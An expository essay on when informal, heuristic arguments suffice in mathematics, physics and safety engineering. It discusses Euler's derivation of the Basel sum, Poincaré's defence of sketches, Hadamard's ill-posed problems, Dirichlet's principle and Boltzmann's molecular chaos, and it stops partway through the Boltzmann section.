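# Informal but Convincing Arguments in Science and Safety: When They Suffice and When Proof Is Needed

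## What separates an informal argument from a proof?

An informal argument tries to convince competent readers even though stated rules do not justify all of its steps. It may contain gaps, often ones its author knows about. Much of science relies on such arguments. A physicist manipulates an integral that no theorem covers, gets a number and compares it with an experiment. An engineer approves a bridge after calculations that treat the steel as uniform, although real steel never quite is. Henri Poincaré, the French mathematician and physicist, thought that physics needs no more than a sketch of this kind. It is harder to say whether a sketch is also enough when lives depend on the conclusion, and the answer depends partly on what a proof has that a sketch lacks.

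Arguments come in grades. Numerical evidence consists of computed cases or digits that agree with a claim. A heuristic argument reaches an answer from simplifying assumptions that its author has not justified. A rigorous proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose that experts accept as complete. A formal proof is one in a fixed logical language, so that a computer program can check every step. All four exist for a single claim about an infinite sum:

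1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 + … = π²/6

### Euler's sum

Pietro Mengoli asked for the value of this sum in 1650. Jacob Bernoulli, professor of mathematics at Basel, showed that it lies between 1 and 2 but could not find the exact value, and he asked in print for anyone who did to write to him. *Euler's constant* (Lagarias, 2013) traces the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler's work on the problem from 1731 on.

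He began with digits. Adding the terms one by one is hopeless, since after n terms the running total still falls short by about 1/n, and a million terms give five or six decimals. Euler rewrote the sum as (log 2)² plus a second series whose terms shrink by more than half each time. By Lagarias's account this gave him 1.644924, which is wrong in the fifth decimal (other accounts credit him with the correct 1.644934). A better summation method soon gave him twenty decimals. In the paper that he presented to the St Petersburg Academy in December 1735, Euler, in *On the sums of series of reciprocals*, multiplied his decimal by six, took the square root and found 3.141592653589793238, which is π to eighteen places. (The English translation prints the decimal for the sum with an 8 missing after 1.64493406684. The root is right, so somebody miscopied.)

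Eighteen matching digits do not prove that two numbers are exactly equal, however convincing they look. The number e^(π√163) has twelve nines after its decimal point but is not a whole number. Levy (2016) argues in *Challenges to Some Philosophical Claims About Mathematics* that agreement to a million digits persuades only people who already believe that the two expressions are not too complicated, because expressions that are complicated enough could first differ at the next digit.

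Euler also had a derivation, which starts from school algebra. If a polynomial equals 1 at x = 0 and has the zeros a and −a, b and −b, then it is the product (1 − x²/a²)(1 − x²/b²). Multiplying this out gives −(1/a² + 1/b²) as the coefficient of x², so the zeros determine the coefficients.

Now take sin x / x. Its power series is 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …, which looks like a polynomial that never stops. It equals 1 at x = 0, and its zeros are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler treated it as a polynomial of infinite degree and wrote

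sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) …

The coefficient of x² is −1/6 on the left and −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) on the right. Setting the two equal and multiplying by −π² gives the sum, π²/6.

### Where the gap is

The algebra is sound for polynomials, and *Euler's proof*, a short teaching note, explains why. Two polynomials with the same zeros and the same degree can differ only by a constant factor, and the value at 0 fixes that constant. This argument depends on the degree, so it does not apply to sin x / x, which has no degree.

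Multiplying sin x / x by e^(x²) shows why the loss matters. This factor is never zero and equals 1 at x = 0, so the new function has exactly the zeros that Euler listed and the same value at 0. But e^(x²) begins 1 + x² + …, so the coefficient of x² in the new function is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. Euler's recipe would then give −5π²/6, which is easy to recognize as wrong because the sum contains only positive numbers. With the milder factor e^(−x²/1000), the recipe gives about 1.6548, which is plausible, and only an independent computation of the sum would reveal the error.

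Sandifer (2004), in *Basel Problem with Integrals*, makes the same objection with e^x in place of e^(x²), and notes that nobody seems to have raised it in Euler's time. The better example is e^(x²), because Euler's product contains only even powers of x and he could easily have dismissed e^x. His contemporaries worried instead that his list of zeros was incomplete, since, as Daniel Bernoulli pointed out, the sine might also have non-real zeros.

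A formula Euler published in a follow-up paper answers Bernoulli's doubt. The sine of z equals (e^(iz) − e^(−iz))/2i, where i is the square root of −1, and this is zero only when z is a whole multiple of π. The factor e^(x²) is ruled out because it grows too fast. Over the complex numbers, sin x never gets larger than e^|x|, whereas e^(x²) eventually exceeds every bound of that kind. In the nineteenth century Karl Weierstrass proved that the zeros of such a function determine it up to a factor e^(g(x)), with g unknown, and Jacques Hadamard then showed that slow growth severely restricts g. For sin x / x, whose zeros form pairs ±kπ, g can only be a + bx. The function takes the same value at x and −x, so b = 0, and it equals 1 at x = 0, so a = 0. The extra factor is therefore 1, and the product is exactly as Euler wrote it.

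There is also a route that stays with honest polynomials until the last moment. Euler himself took something like it in a textbook of 1748, where he treated the series as a polynomial whose order is a specific infinite number. *Interpreting the infinitesimal mathematics of Leibniz and Euler* (2016) argues that his steps have close counterparts in modern theories of infinitesimals. In finite terms, take an odd number n and the polynomial

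[(1 + ix/n)ⁿ − (1 − ix/n)ⁿ] / (2ix)

The polynomial has degree n − 1, its value at 0 is 1, and its zeros are n·tan(kπ/n) for k = ±1, ±2, …, ±(n − 1)/2. The school rule now applies without any unproved assumption, and comparing the coefficients of x² shows that the sum of 1/(n·tan(kπ/n))², for k from 1 to (n − 1)/2, is exactly (n − 1)(n − 2)/(6n²). For n = 3, both sides are 1/27.

As n grows, the right side tends to 1/6, and each term on the left tends to 1/(k²π²). The limit of the sum equals the sum of these limits, which isn't guaranteed when the number of terms is also growing. It holds here because tan θ is larger than θ for angles between zero and a right angle, so no term exceeds 1/(k²π²), and these bounds have a finite sum. Euler's argument by analogy lacked this justification for going from the finite to the infinite.

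### When does a derivation become a proof?

Historians disagree about when Euler first had a proof of his formula for the sum of the reciprocal squares. *Eulers Horizonte* (2025) judges that his 1735 argument would hardly have passed as a proof even in his own day. *Euler and the Gammafunction* (2019) counts the follow-up paper, a year later, as his first complete solution, while Sandifer thinks that paper did little to clarify the matter. There is little dispute about a third paper, which Euler wrote in French for a literary journal in 1741 and which avoids infinite products. Euler integrates the arc length s over a quarter circle, which gives π²/8, then computes the same quantity from the power series for the arcsine and gets 1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + …, the sum over odd squares. The even squares contribute a quarter of the full sum, so the full sum is four thirds of π²/8, or π²/6. Lagarias calls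 this proof "rigorous and unarguable"; Sandifer would add a few routine steps about convergence.

If the standard for an argument is whether experts accept it, there will be disputes like the one over the follow-up paper. Levy describes how modern mathematics mostly avoids them. People can judge arguments case by case, by taste and by whether they convince, which is how he thinks physicists work and how everybody worked before the twentieth century. Or they can fix in advance what counts as a proof. Mathematicians today seldom write their proofs out under such rules, but they accept a proof as rigorous when they can see that someone with enough patience could do so. If a purported proof then fails, it fails because of a definite mistake, not because people disagree about standards of rigour.

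A formal proof takes the patience to write out every inference. Mathlib, the shared library of a proof-checking program called Lean, contains a formal proof of Euler's result that the sum of 1/n² over the positive integers is π²/6, and software has checked every step down to the axioms. Lean's version of the statement starts the sum at n = 0, which looks like a division by zero, but it is correct because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what was intended. The hardware and software could also be faulty, and Levy lists trust in them among the things that separate a valid proof from the knowledge that one has it. These concerns don't matter much for Euler's sum, since dozens of independent proofs agree, but they matter more for an argument of ten thousand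 steps that three people have read.

### Why Euler was right to believe it

In 1735 Euler had a derivation with a gap in it and a formula that matched the numerical sum to many digits. Each made up for a weakness in the other. The match was unlikely to be a coincidence, because the formula came from an argument and not from a search through thousands of candidate expressions. The derivation could have missed a factor such as e^(cx²), but such a factor would shift the predicted sum by π² times c. Agreement to eighteen decimals therefore ruled out any c larger than about 10⁻¹⁹, although nobody in Euler's circle put it that way.

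The same method also gave Euler π⁴/90 for the sum of the reciprocals of the fourth powers. Applied to the equation sin x = 1, it gave 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, which Leibniz had found long before by other means. Euler called this agreement "a great confirmation" for anyone who thought the method unreliable.

In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, Polya calls this pattern plausible reasoning and distinguishes it from demonstrative reasoning, which is final. He describes plausible reasoning as "hazardous, controversial, and provisional", but also as the support for everything people believe outside mathematics and logic. Its standards are fluid, and no theory of it is as widely accepted as logic. *Is it plausible* (2023), which discusses Polya's treatment of Euler, states one such inference as the maxim that confidence in a conjecture goes up if the conjecture implies true things.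 The same text notes that this inference is also called the "inferential fallacy". Both descriptions are fair, because true consequences never prove a premise, but a premise that keeps producing surprising truths deserves more belief than one that nobody has tested.

Euler went too far when he concluded that nobody should doubt the method's other results. Every function on which he tried it was built from the sine and grew slowly enough for the method to work. He never tested a case like e^(x²)·sin x / x, where it fails. His evidence supported the value π²/6 very well and the product for the sine nearly as well, but it gave much weaker support to the general rule that zeros determine a function, which is false. Checking a method's consequences gives confidence about the kinds of cases checked. Polya saw no harm in heuristic reasoning itself. In a passage that *Euler and Heuristic Reasoning*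 reproduces, he objects to confusing it with rigorous proof or, worse, passing it off as one.

### True, believable, safe to act on

Euler's case makes it easy to confuse three questions, because he did well on all of them. The first is whether the conclusion is true, and the second is whether a person has good enough reasons to believe it. The answer to either can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Someone who had guessed π²/6 in 1700 would have been right without any justification, and a technician who reads a well-maintained gauge that broke an hour ago has a justified belief that is false.

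Whether a person is justified in acting on the belief depends on what they could gain or lose as well as on the evidence. Suppose that acting brings a gain G if the conclusion is true and a loss L if it is false, measured on the same scale, and that doing nothing brings neither. Acting is then better on average when the probability of the conclusion is higher than L/(L + G). If Euler stood to lose about as much reputation from an error as he would gain from a success, he needed to be just over half sure before he announced his result, and he was far surer than that. If the loss is ten thousand times the gain, the probability must be above 0.9999, so an argument that is more than strong enough to justify publication can still be much too weak to justify opening a dam.

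People can also reasonably act on a claim they think is unlikely. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a gas leak is enough to justify clearing a building. The formula also leaves out an option that people usually have, which is to wait and look for more evidence, although waiting has drawbacks too, sometimes serious ones.

### What a safety claim asserts

A safety claim is a claim that a specific system, used in a specific way, has an acceptably low risk of causing a specific harm. An example is "The chance that this footbridge collapses in the next fifty years, with at most 400 people on it and winds below 30 metres per second, is under one in a million, and that is low enough." "This footbridge is safe" is too vague to qualify because it doesn't specify the harm or the conditions of use. Whether a risk is low enough is a judgement about how much risk people should bear, which no calculation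 or experiment can settle.

An engineer can prove, to any standard of rigour, that if the bridge's beams have a certain stiffness and the load stays below a certain figure, then the stress nowhere exceeds a certain limit. The proof doesn't show that the real bridge meets those conditions. Someone has to find out whether the mill delivered the grade of steel on the invoice, how fast the joints rust, and whether a festival crowd stays under 400. The answers come from measurement, inspection and past experience, and they rest on what Polya calls plausible reasoning. He holds that demonstrative reasoning, the kind used in proofs, cannot by itself yield essentially new knowledge of the world.

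This also applies to software. A formal proof about a program uses a mathematical description of the program and the machine that runs it, but the physical chip may not match that description. Even with a flawless proof, a safety claim therefore depends on premises that someone has to support by other means. Engineers who need to defend such a claim write a safety case, a structured argument that sets out those premises and the evidence for them.

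## Why did Poincaré think a sketch is enough for physics?

Poincaré (1907), in *The Value of Science*, held that a physicist may stop at a sketch because a physicist can only measure approximately. The book appeared in French in 1905, and the 1907 edition is George Bruce Halsted's English translation. The argument is in the chapter "Analysis and Physics", which discusses how physicists and analysts help each other. (Analysis is the part of mathematics that deals with limits, continuity and slopes, roughly calculus with proofs.) The chapter grew out of an address that Poincaré wrote for the first International Congress of Mathematicians, held in Zurich in 1897. *La place des principes dans la physique mathématique au sens de Poincaré* quotes a line he wrote that year, saying that the two fields are more than good neighbours, because they penetrate each other.

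Physicists give analysts problems, and sometimes clues to the answers. Poincaré's main example is Laplace's equation, which appears in the theories of gravitation, flowing liquids, electricity, magnetism and heat, and also in the pure mathematics of functions of a complex variable. An analyst studying those functions can picture a current or a flow and see at once what deduction would show only step by step. Poincaré thought mathematicians had made all their important discoveries by guessing first and proving afterwards.

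Mathematicians can even borrow an argument from physics. The German mathematician Felix Klein wanted to know whether a given Riemann surface always has a function with prescribed singularities. A Riemann surface is a surface, possibly with holes, on which one can do calculus with complex numbers, and a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite or otherwise misbehaves. In *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, Poincaré (1905) says that Klein imagined the surface as a sheet of metal whose conductivity varies in a suitable way, and connected two of its points to the poles of a battery. A current must then flow, and the way it spreads over the metal defines a function with the singularities Klein wanted. This works because the voltage in such a sheet obeys Laplace's equation everywhere except at the wires, and the real part of a well-behaved complex function obeys the same equation.

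Klein knew that this was only a sketch, Poincaré says, and published it anyway, probably finding in it "a kind of moral certainty". The confidence is reasonable. If the equation describes metal sheets, and current does flow in metal sheets, it would be odd if the equation had no solution. But a real sheet has thickness and is made of atoms, so it obeys the equation only approximately, and Klein's theorem is about exact solutions. (The usual way to close the gap was Dirichlet's principle, which had troubles of its own.)

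### The argument from measurement

Poincaré found it puzzling that a demonstration too loose for the analyst could be good enough for the physicist. Rigour seems to have no degrees, since an argument is either a deduction or it isn't.

Poincaré begins by saying that the hard part of being rigorous is almost always proving that a quantity tends to a limit, or that a function is continuous or has a derivative. A function is continuous if its value changes only slightly when its input changes slightly enough, and its derivative is its slope. An analyst reading an argument about nature objects at these steps.

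Poincaré then notes that the physicist's numbers come from experiments and are never exact. Any function, he says, differs by as little as one likes from a continuous function and from a discontinuous one. The physicist can therefore suppose that the function is continuous or discontinuous, and that it has a derivative or doesn't, and no present or future experiment will contradict the choice. The convenient choice is to treat every function in the calculation as a polynomial. Polynomials are continuous and have derivatives of every order, so the difficulties that stop the analyst never come up.

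Suppose a physicist has measured the temperature at fifty points along a metal rod, each to within a tenth of a degree. Some polynomial passes through all fifty readings, and so does a ragged function that jumps between every two neighbouring points. The physicist can't tell from the readings which function is right, and still couldn't with five thousand readings from a better thermometer.

Poincaré concludes that the sketch that suffices for physics differs from the deduction that analysis requires, but that either can help in finding the other. He adds that so many sketches had already been turned into rigorous proofs that doing so was now easy. He says he could give many examples, but gives none for fear of tiring the reader. A little earlier in the chapter he describes Klein's battery, an argument borrowed from physics, but he doesn't claim there that anyone had since turned it into a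 proof. He also mentions many infinite series used in mathematical physics whose convergence nobody doubted but nobody had proved, and confidently predicts that later investigators will prove it.

Poincaré's two claims support different conclusions. If measurement makes questions of continuity irrelevant to physics, a physicist loses nothing when a sketch never becomes a proof. If sketches usually do become proofs, that is evidence that they are usually right, whatever the reason. Settling the second claim requires historical evidence, but the first is partly mathematical, so we can check it directly.

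### Can a function be close to both kinds?

We can measure the distance between two functions on an interval by the largest gap between their graphs. By this measure, Poincaré's statement is a theorem for continuous functions. Weierstrass proved that for any continuous function on an interval that includes its endpoints, and any margin of error, some polynomial stays within that margin of the function over the whole interval. A discontinuous approximation is even easier to find. If we cut the interval into pieces so short that the function hardly varies on any of them, and replace it on each piece with a constant, we get a step function as close to the original as we like.

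By this measure, the statement is false for functions that already have jumps. If a function jumps from 0 to 1, every continuous function misses it by at least about a half somewhere, because a continuous function has nearly the same value just before the jump and just after it. Poincaré's argument can still work, because a physicist's clock is inexact too. If the clock resolves only nanoseconds, a record of a lamp being switched on fits a sudden jump and a steep ramp lasting a picosecond equally well. Two functions are then "close" when the available instruments can't distinguish them, and in that sense the physicist is free to choose between them.

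### What the choice can change

The physicist is free to choose an assumption, but it doesn't follow that every conclusion drawn from it is sound. Compare the function that is zero everywhere with

(1/n)·sin(n²x)

for some large whole number n. The second function never gets further than 1/n from zero. Its slope is n·cos(n²x), which reaches n. With n = 1,000 the two functions agree to within a thousandth, yet one is flat and the other is in places as steep as 1,000. A physicist who measures to a thousandth and supposes that the function is zero will conclude that the slope is zero. A colleague with the same data and the same freedom can suppose the other function and conclude that the slope reaches 1,000. Poincaré's argument, as he stated it, permits both conclusions, and they can't both be right.

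Areas are much less sensitive to small changes in a function. If two functions stay within a thousandth of each other on an interval of length 1, the areas under them also differ by at most a thousandth. A physicist who needs the area only to that accuracy can use either function.

A physicist would probably object that no real temperature wiggles 160,000 times in a metre. This is a good objection, because heat flows from hot places to cold ones and would wipe out such ripples almost at once. But the physicist is then ignoring the ripples because of a fact about heat, not because the thermometer is inaccurate.

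### Hadamard's objection to polynomials

Hadamard, who had completed the theory behind Euler's product, took up a closely related question in his 1911 lectures at Columbia University, published in *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (Hadamard, 1915). He asked which problems about the equations of physics are "correctly set", or well-posed, as mathematicians now say. A well-posed problem has exactly one solution, which changes only slightly when the data change slightly. In the lecture, Hadamard defines a correctly set problem by existence and uniqueness, by analogy with algebra. He brings in the condition about small changes in the data as a reason for rejecting problems that fail it.

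Hadamard reports that some mathematicians saw no harm in assuming that the data of a problem are given by power series, since a polynomial can come as near as one likes to any function. Poincaré allowed the physicist the same substitution, although Hadamard doesn't mention Poincaré. Hadamard answers that Weierstrass's theorem gives an approximation to the data and "nothing of the kind for the unknown". In the problem he had in mind, a tiny change in the data can alter the solution completely.

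An engineer who wants to know how hot the inside of a furnace wall is, and can reach only the outside, has a problem of this kind. Take the thickness of the wall as the unit of length, let x run along the outer face and let y be the depth. If the temperature u is steady and varies only in these two directions, it satisfies Laplace's equation:

∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0

On the outer face, where y = 0, the engineer measures the temperature and also the heat flow, which gives the rate at which temperature changes with depth. Suppose that both are zero (counting temperature from some reference value). Then u = 0 throughout the wall. Now leave the surface temperature at zero and change the slope very slightly, from 0 to (1/n)·sin(nx). The solution becomes

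u = (1/n²)·sin(nx)·sinh(ny)

where sinh z is (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and grows exponentially. Differentiating twice in x multiplies u by −n² and differentiating twice in y multiplies it by n², so the sum is zero, as it should be. With n = 20 the measured slope has changed by at most 0.05 degrees per wall thickness. At the inner face, where y = 1, the temperature now swings by about 606,000 degrees in each direction.

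More accurate instruments don't solve this problem. With n = 100, the ripple changes the slope by at most 0.01, but the size of the swing at the inner face is a forty-digit number. However small the measurement error is, some ripple is too small to detect and still makes the answer badly wrong.

The engineer cannot always catch the ripple by its roughness. That check could work for the slope (1/n)·sin(nx), which is small but has a second derivative as large as n. It fails for a version of Hadamard's example that Biler and Nadzieja give in *Partial Differential Equations*. There the slope in y is zero at the surface, and the surface temperature is e^(−√k)·cos(kx). The solution is e^(−√k)·cos(kx)·cosh(ky), where cosh z is (e^z + e^(−z))/2. As k grows, the surface temperature and all its derivatives shrink to zero, but the solution grows without limit at every depth below the surface.

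Changing one sign in the equation removes the trouble. Let t stand for time, and take the equation for waves on a string, with the unit of time chosen so that the wave speed is 1:

∂²u/∂t² − ∂²u/∂x² = 0

If the string starts with zero displacement and velocity (1/n)·sin(nx), the solution is (1/n²)·sin(nx)·sin(nt), so the string never moves further than 1/n², or 0.0025 for n = 20. Here sin(nt) replaces the exponentially growing sinh. Hadamard remarks that nobody could have guessed that so much would depend on a sign, but that it agrees with the physics. The wave equation describes how something moves from a given start, and a small push at the start should have a small effect. Laplace's equation also behaves well when the problem is the physically natural one. If the engineer could measure the temperature all the way round the wall, an error of a tenth of a degree there would change the calculated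 temperature inside by at most a tenth of a degree.

Hadamard was a little too severe in thinking that a calculation whose result is "utterly changed by an infinitesimal error in starting" can have no meaning in applications. Engineers estimate temperatures in places they can't reach by adding something they know, for example that nothing in the furnace is hotter than 2,000 degrees. This excludes the absurd solution and makes estimates for points part of the way into the wall usable again. But this bound is then a premise of the argument, and someone needs a reason to believe it.

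### Duhem and the bull's forehead

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, had already drawn a more general lesson in 1906 from an earlier paper by Hadamard. *On the Philosophical Import of Some Accomplishments of Newton da Costa* (Guillaume, 2011) reprints the passages. Hadamard had studied geodesics, the paths that a particle follows when it slides over a curved surface with nothing else pushing it. Duhem asks his reader to imagine the forehead of a bull whose horns and ears stretch out to infinity. Some geodesics on this surface form closed loops. Some circle one horn forever, or alternate between horns and ears according to a rule. Others turn for a while and then run off to infinity along a horn or an ear.

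The exact starting point and initial direction completely determine the path, including whether it stays or leaves. But a physicist knows the starting point only to within a small spot and the direction only to within a narrow bundle of lines. Take a path that circles the right horn forever. However small the spot and the bundle are, they contain other starts whose paths circle the horn many times and then escape, and such starts exist for either horn and either ear. With a more precise measurement, the remaining escaping paths make more turns before they leave, but some always remain. The mathematical deduction is correct, but Duhem calls it "forever unutilizable" for the physicist.

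Unlike the furnace wall problem, the particle's motion is well-posed over any fixed stretch of time, so a precise enough starting state gives a precise position ten seconds later. Only the question about all future time has no usable answer. Whether small errors matter can therefore depend on the question, even when the equation and the data stay the same.

Duhem was criticizing deductions that are rigorous but useless, while Poincaré was defending loose ones that are useful. But Duhem's requirement applies to both. For a deduction to help a physicist, he says, someone must prove not only that an exactly true premise has an exactly true consequence, but also that the consequence stays approximately true when the premise is only approximately true. They must also work out how large the error in the result can be for a given error in the data. On Duhem's view, the inaccuracy of measurement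 therefore gives physicists more to prove, whereas Poincaré had treated it as a reason they could prove less.

### A narrower licence

Poincaré's argument holds if a physicist replaces a function with a more convenient one only when any replacement that the measurements allow would change the conclusion only slightly. How much change is acceptable depends on what the conclusion is for. When this condition is met, it doesn't matter to the result whether the true function is continuous or has a derivative. The condition is met for the area under a curve, the string and the particle ten seconds from now, but not for the slope, the inner face of the furnace or the particle's eventual fate.

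A yes-or-no conclusion from a simplified calculation needs a margin larger than the possible error. Suppose a beam fails at a stress of 250 units, and an engineer's simplifications could shift the calculated stress by at most 10. If the calculated stress is 60, the simplifications can't change the conclusion that the beam holds. If it is 245, they could, because the true stress might be as high as 255.

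Often the evidence that a conclusion is stable comes from experiments rather than proof. If an experimenter repeats a measurement many times, starting slightly differently each time, and always gets nearly the same result, the system evidently doesn't magnify small differences under those conditions. This is probably why Poincaré's rule served physicists so well. They mostly study effects they can reproduce, and an effect that depended on the hundredth decimal of the starting position would be hard to reproduce. The experiments give much less support for applying the same theory to untested conditions.

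Poincaré's defence of sketches also covers only gaps that concern limits, continuity and derivatives. He said that the difficulties almost always concern these, but Euler's gap was an exception. The function e^(x²)·sin x / x defeats Euler's recipe yet is as smooth as sin x / x, so treating every function as smooth would not have exposed the error. The inaccuracy of measurement doesn't excuse a forgotten case or a wrong sign either.

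### What he asked of mathematicians

Poincaré did not think a sketch was enough in mathematics. In *The future of Mathematics* (1908), he wrote, "Exactness is not everything, but without it there is nothing," and said a demonstration that lacks it "is nothing at all". He immediately warned against taking this too literally, since it would imply that there was no mathematics before about 1820. He thought earlier mathematicians had seen many of the points their successors laboured over, but had passed over them too quickly. He also disliked how long rigorous proofs were getting, because readers lose sight of the whole, and he suggested better concepts as the remedy. For example, once somebody had introduced the term "uniform convergence", mathematicians no longer had to repeat a whole family of long, correct arguments.

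Poincaré had good reason to distrust intuition in mathematics. Some continuous functions have no derivative, although earlier generations would have called it obvious that every curve has a tangent. Poincaré explains that nobody can picture a line without width, so people picture both a curve and a straight line as narrow bands, which they can always place so that they overlap slightly without crossing. The straight band then looks like a tangent. A physicist who plots measurements with their errors also gets a narrow band, and its width leaves a choice of functions that fit inside it. There may be nothing for the physicist to know beyond the band itself, whereas the mathematician is asking about the line inside it.

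In the same essay, he considers the complaint that rigour cuts mathematics off from reality. A mathematician who can't prove something about a vaguely conceived object replaces the object with a precise definition and proves the result for that. Critics said this only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the real object fits the definition. Poincaré replied that it splits the difficulty into a mathematical part, which now has a proof, and a part that depends on experience, for which it would be unreasonable to demand one. Similarly, the engineer can prove a theorem about a bridge, but whether the mill delivered the steel that the theorem assumes is a matter of experience.

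In his own work on the equations of physics, Poincaré tried to do better than a sketch. He said in the introduction to an 1890 paper that he would aim for complete rigour wherever he could, partly because the equations are also used in pure analysis, where half-rigour would not be acceptable. Yet he didn't think that a mathematical form guarantees anything about the world. In *The Foundations of Science*, Poincaré (1913) says that the mathematical method, with its apparent rigour, often inspires "a confidence nothing warrants" and keeps people from looking around them. British physicists, who preferred mechanical models, tolerated contradictions that mathematics would have exposed at once. He thought this was mostly lucky, because they would otherwise have thrown away models that led to brilliant results.

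### The error in the prize memoir

Poincaré had recently trusted a proof of his own that contained a mistake. In January 1889 he won a prize offered by King Oscar II of Sweden for a memoir on the three-body problem, the problem of how three bodies move under each other's gravity. He had concentrated on the case in which the third body is too light to disturb the other two, and he believed he had proved a form of stability for it. The judges, Weierstrass, Charles Hermite and Gösta Mittag-Leffler, were among Europe's leading mathematicians, but they didn't find the mistake.

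Edvard Phragmén, a young mathematician who was preparing the memoir for the journal *Acta Mathematica*, asked Poincaré to clarify some obscure passages. While working on the answers, Poincaré discovered a serious error elsewhere in the memoir. Mittag-Leffler, the journal's editor, had to recall the copies already printed. Poincaré paid for the new printing, which cost more than the prize was worth, and the corrected memoir appeared in 1890.

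The error concerned the paths near an unstable periodic orbit, which repeats itself but can be upset by a slight push. The paths that approach this orbit over time form one surface, and the paths that move away from it form another. Poincaré thought he had shown that the two surfaces join into a single closed surface, which other paths could not have crossed. In general, the two surfaces intersect instead. One intersection leads to infinitely many more, and paths that start very close together near the intersections can have entirely different futures, much as they do on Duhem's bull.

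Poincaré made this mistake in what was meant to be a proof, so it doesn't count against sketches in particular. But the separation he missed between the surfaces was extremely small. In an example he worked out for the corrected version, it shrinks faster than any power of the small parameter μ in the equations, as e^(−1/√μ) does. For μ = 0.001, roughly Jupiter's mass as a fraction of the Sun's, e^(−1/√μ) is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Every term of its expansion in powers of √μ is zero, so computing more terms of the series would never have shown Poincaré that the surfaces separate.

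## What happened when mathematicians tried to prove what physicists had sketched?

Poincaré also trusted sketches because he thought so many of them had already become proofs. He named none, but at least four famous sketches have histories detailed enough to test his claim. In three of them, the proof confirmed the conclusion, sometimes in a narrower form. In the fourth, about disordered magnets, the first answer was wrong, and physicists replaced it long before any mathematician could prove the right one.

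### Riemann and the least energy

Klein's battery argument assumed that Laplace's equation has a solution on a curved metal surface. Bernhard Riemann, whose theory Klein was explaining, had argued for such solutions from energy. Suppose the voltage has a given value at every point on the edge of a region. Many functions u on the region match those values, and up to a constant factor the energy of each is

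E(u) = ∫ |∇u|²

where |∇u| is the slope of u in its steepest direction. Suppose that u has the least energy of them all, and let v be any function that is zero on the edge. Then u + tv also matches the edge voltages, and its energy is E(u) + 2t∫∇u·∇v + t²E(v). If the middle integral were not zero, a small t with the right sign would lower the energy. So it is zero for every v, and this forces u to satisfy Laplace's equation.

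Riemann relied on this argument in his 1851 dissertation and again in a paper on Abelian functions. In that paper he called it Dirichlet's principle, according to *The Origins of Complex Geometry in the 19th Century* (2015). Dirichlet had taught it in his lectures, and Gauss and William Thomson had used it too.

The weak step is assuming that some function has the least energy. Energies are never negative, so they have a greatest lower bound, but a set of numbers need not contain its greatest lower bound. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … get arbitrarily close to 0, but none of them is 0.

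Weierstrass raised this with Riemann in Berlin in 1859. Riemann was not much troubled, according to the reports that *Ahlfors circle maps and total reality* (2012) collects, because he thought his theorems were true however one derived them. In July 1870, four years after Riemann's death, Weierstrass gave the Berlin Academy an example of a minimum that no function attains. Among smooth functions y with y(−1) = −1 and y(1) = 1, make this integral as small as possible:

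∫ x²·y′(x)² dx, from −1 to 1

If y rises from −1 to 1 between x = −ε and x = ε, with slope 1/ε, and is flat elsewhere, the integral is 2ε/3, or about 0.0067 when ε = 0.01. Rounding off the corners to make y smooth can change the integral by as little as we like, so the greatest lower bound is 0. But the integral can be 0 only if y′ is 0 everywhere except perhaps at x = 0, and a smooth y would then be constant, so it couldn't rise from −1 to 1.

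Weierstrass's integral is not Riemann's energy, so the example refuted Riemann's inference but left open whether his theorems were true. Even so, *Physics in Riemann's mathematical papers* (2017) quotes an account that most mathematicians turned away from Riemann because his existence theorems had lost their support. Repairing the argument took about half a century. Hermann Schwarz recovered some of the results by building the solution through repeated approximation, without using a minimum. Between 1900 and 1904, David Hilbert proved a form of the principle that was sufficient for Riemann's purposes, under boundary conditions that Riemann himself had assumed, as *On the early history of moduli and Teichmüller spaces* (2016) explains.

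In modern terms, the repair starts from two functions u and v whose energies are both within δ of the lower bound m. Their average also matches the edge voltages, so its energy is at least m. The identity

E((u − v)/2) = ½E(u) + ½E(v) − E((u + v)/2)

then shows that (u − v)/2 has energy at most δ. Functions of nearly least energy are therefore close to one another, and they approach a limit. Weierstrass's ramps approach a limit too, but it is a sudden jump, which the problem does not allow. The factor x² makes steepness at x = 0 cost nothing. In Riemann's energy steepness costs the same everywhere, and one can show that the limit is smooth and solves the equation.

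The proof also needed conditions, because the principle is false in general. Friedrich Prym published a counterexample in 1871, and Hadamard gave another in 1906. On a disc, Hadamard's edge values are the sum of sin(n!θ)/n² over n = 1, 2, 3, …, where θ is the angle. Laplace's equation has a solution with these values, but its energy is π times the sum of n!/n⁴, which is infinite. Every other function with the same edge values also has infinite energy, so minimizing the energy can't find the solution. Like Euler, Riemann was right about his theorems but overestimated how widely his method applied.

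### Boltzmann's independent molecules

In 1872 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann wrote down an equation for the density f(t, x, v) of molecules in a thin gas near position x with velocity v at time t. Collisions change this density, and to calculate their effect Boltzmann needed the number of pairs about to collide with velocities v and w. He assumed this number was proportional to f(v)·f(w), which treats the velocities of the two molecules as independent. Physicists call this assumption molecular chaos.

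Collisions undermine the assumption that molecules move independently. Two molecules that have just bounced off each other have related velocities, so if they meet again, directly or through others, multiplying their individual densities gives the wrong result. This is hard to avoid because the exact equation for single molecules involves the density of pairs, the equation for pairs involves the density of triples, and so on.

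In 1876, Josef Loschmidt questioned how Boltzmann's equation could follow from Newton's laws. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so if someone reversed every velocity in a gas, it would retrace its history. But Boltzmann's equation has a direction in time, because in it entropy never falls.

In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the density of a gas of hard spheres converges to the solution of Boltzmann's equation if the spheres start out almost independent. The proof takes a limit in which the spheres become smaller and more numerous while the average time between a sphere's collisions stays fixed. The result does not contradict Loschmidt, because in the reversed gas the spheres about to collide are exactly those that had just collided before the reversal, so they are not independent.

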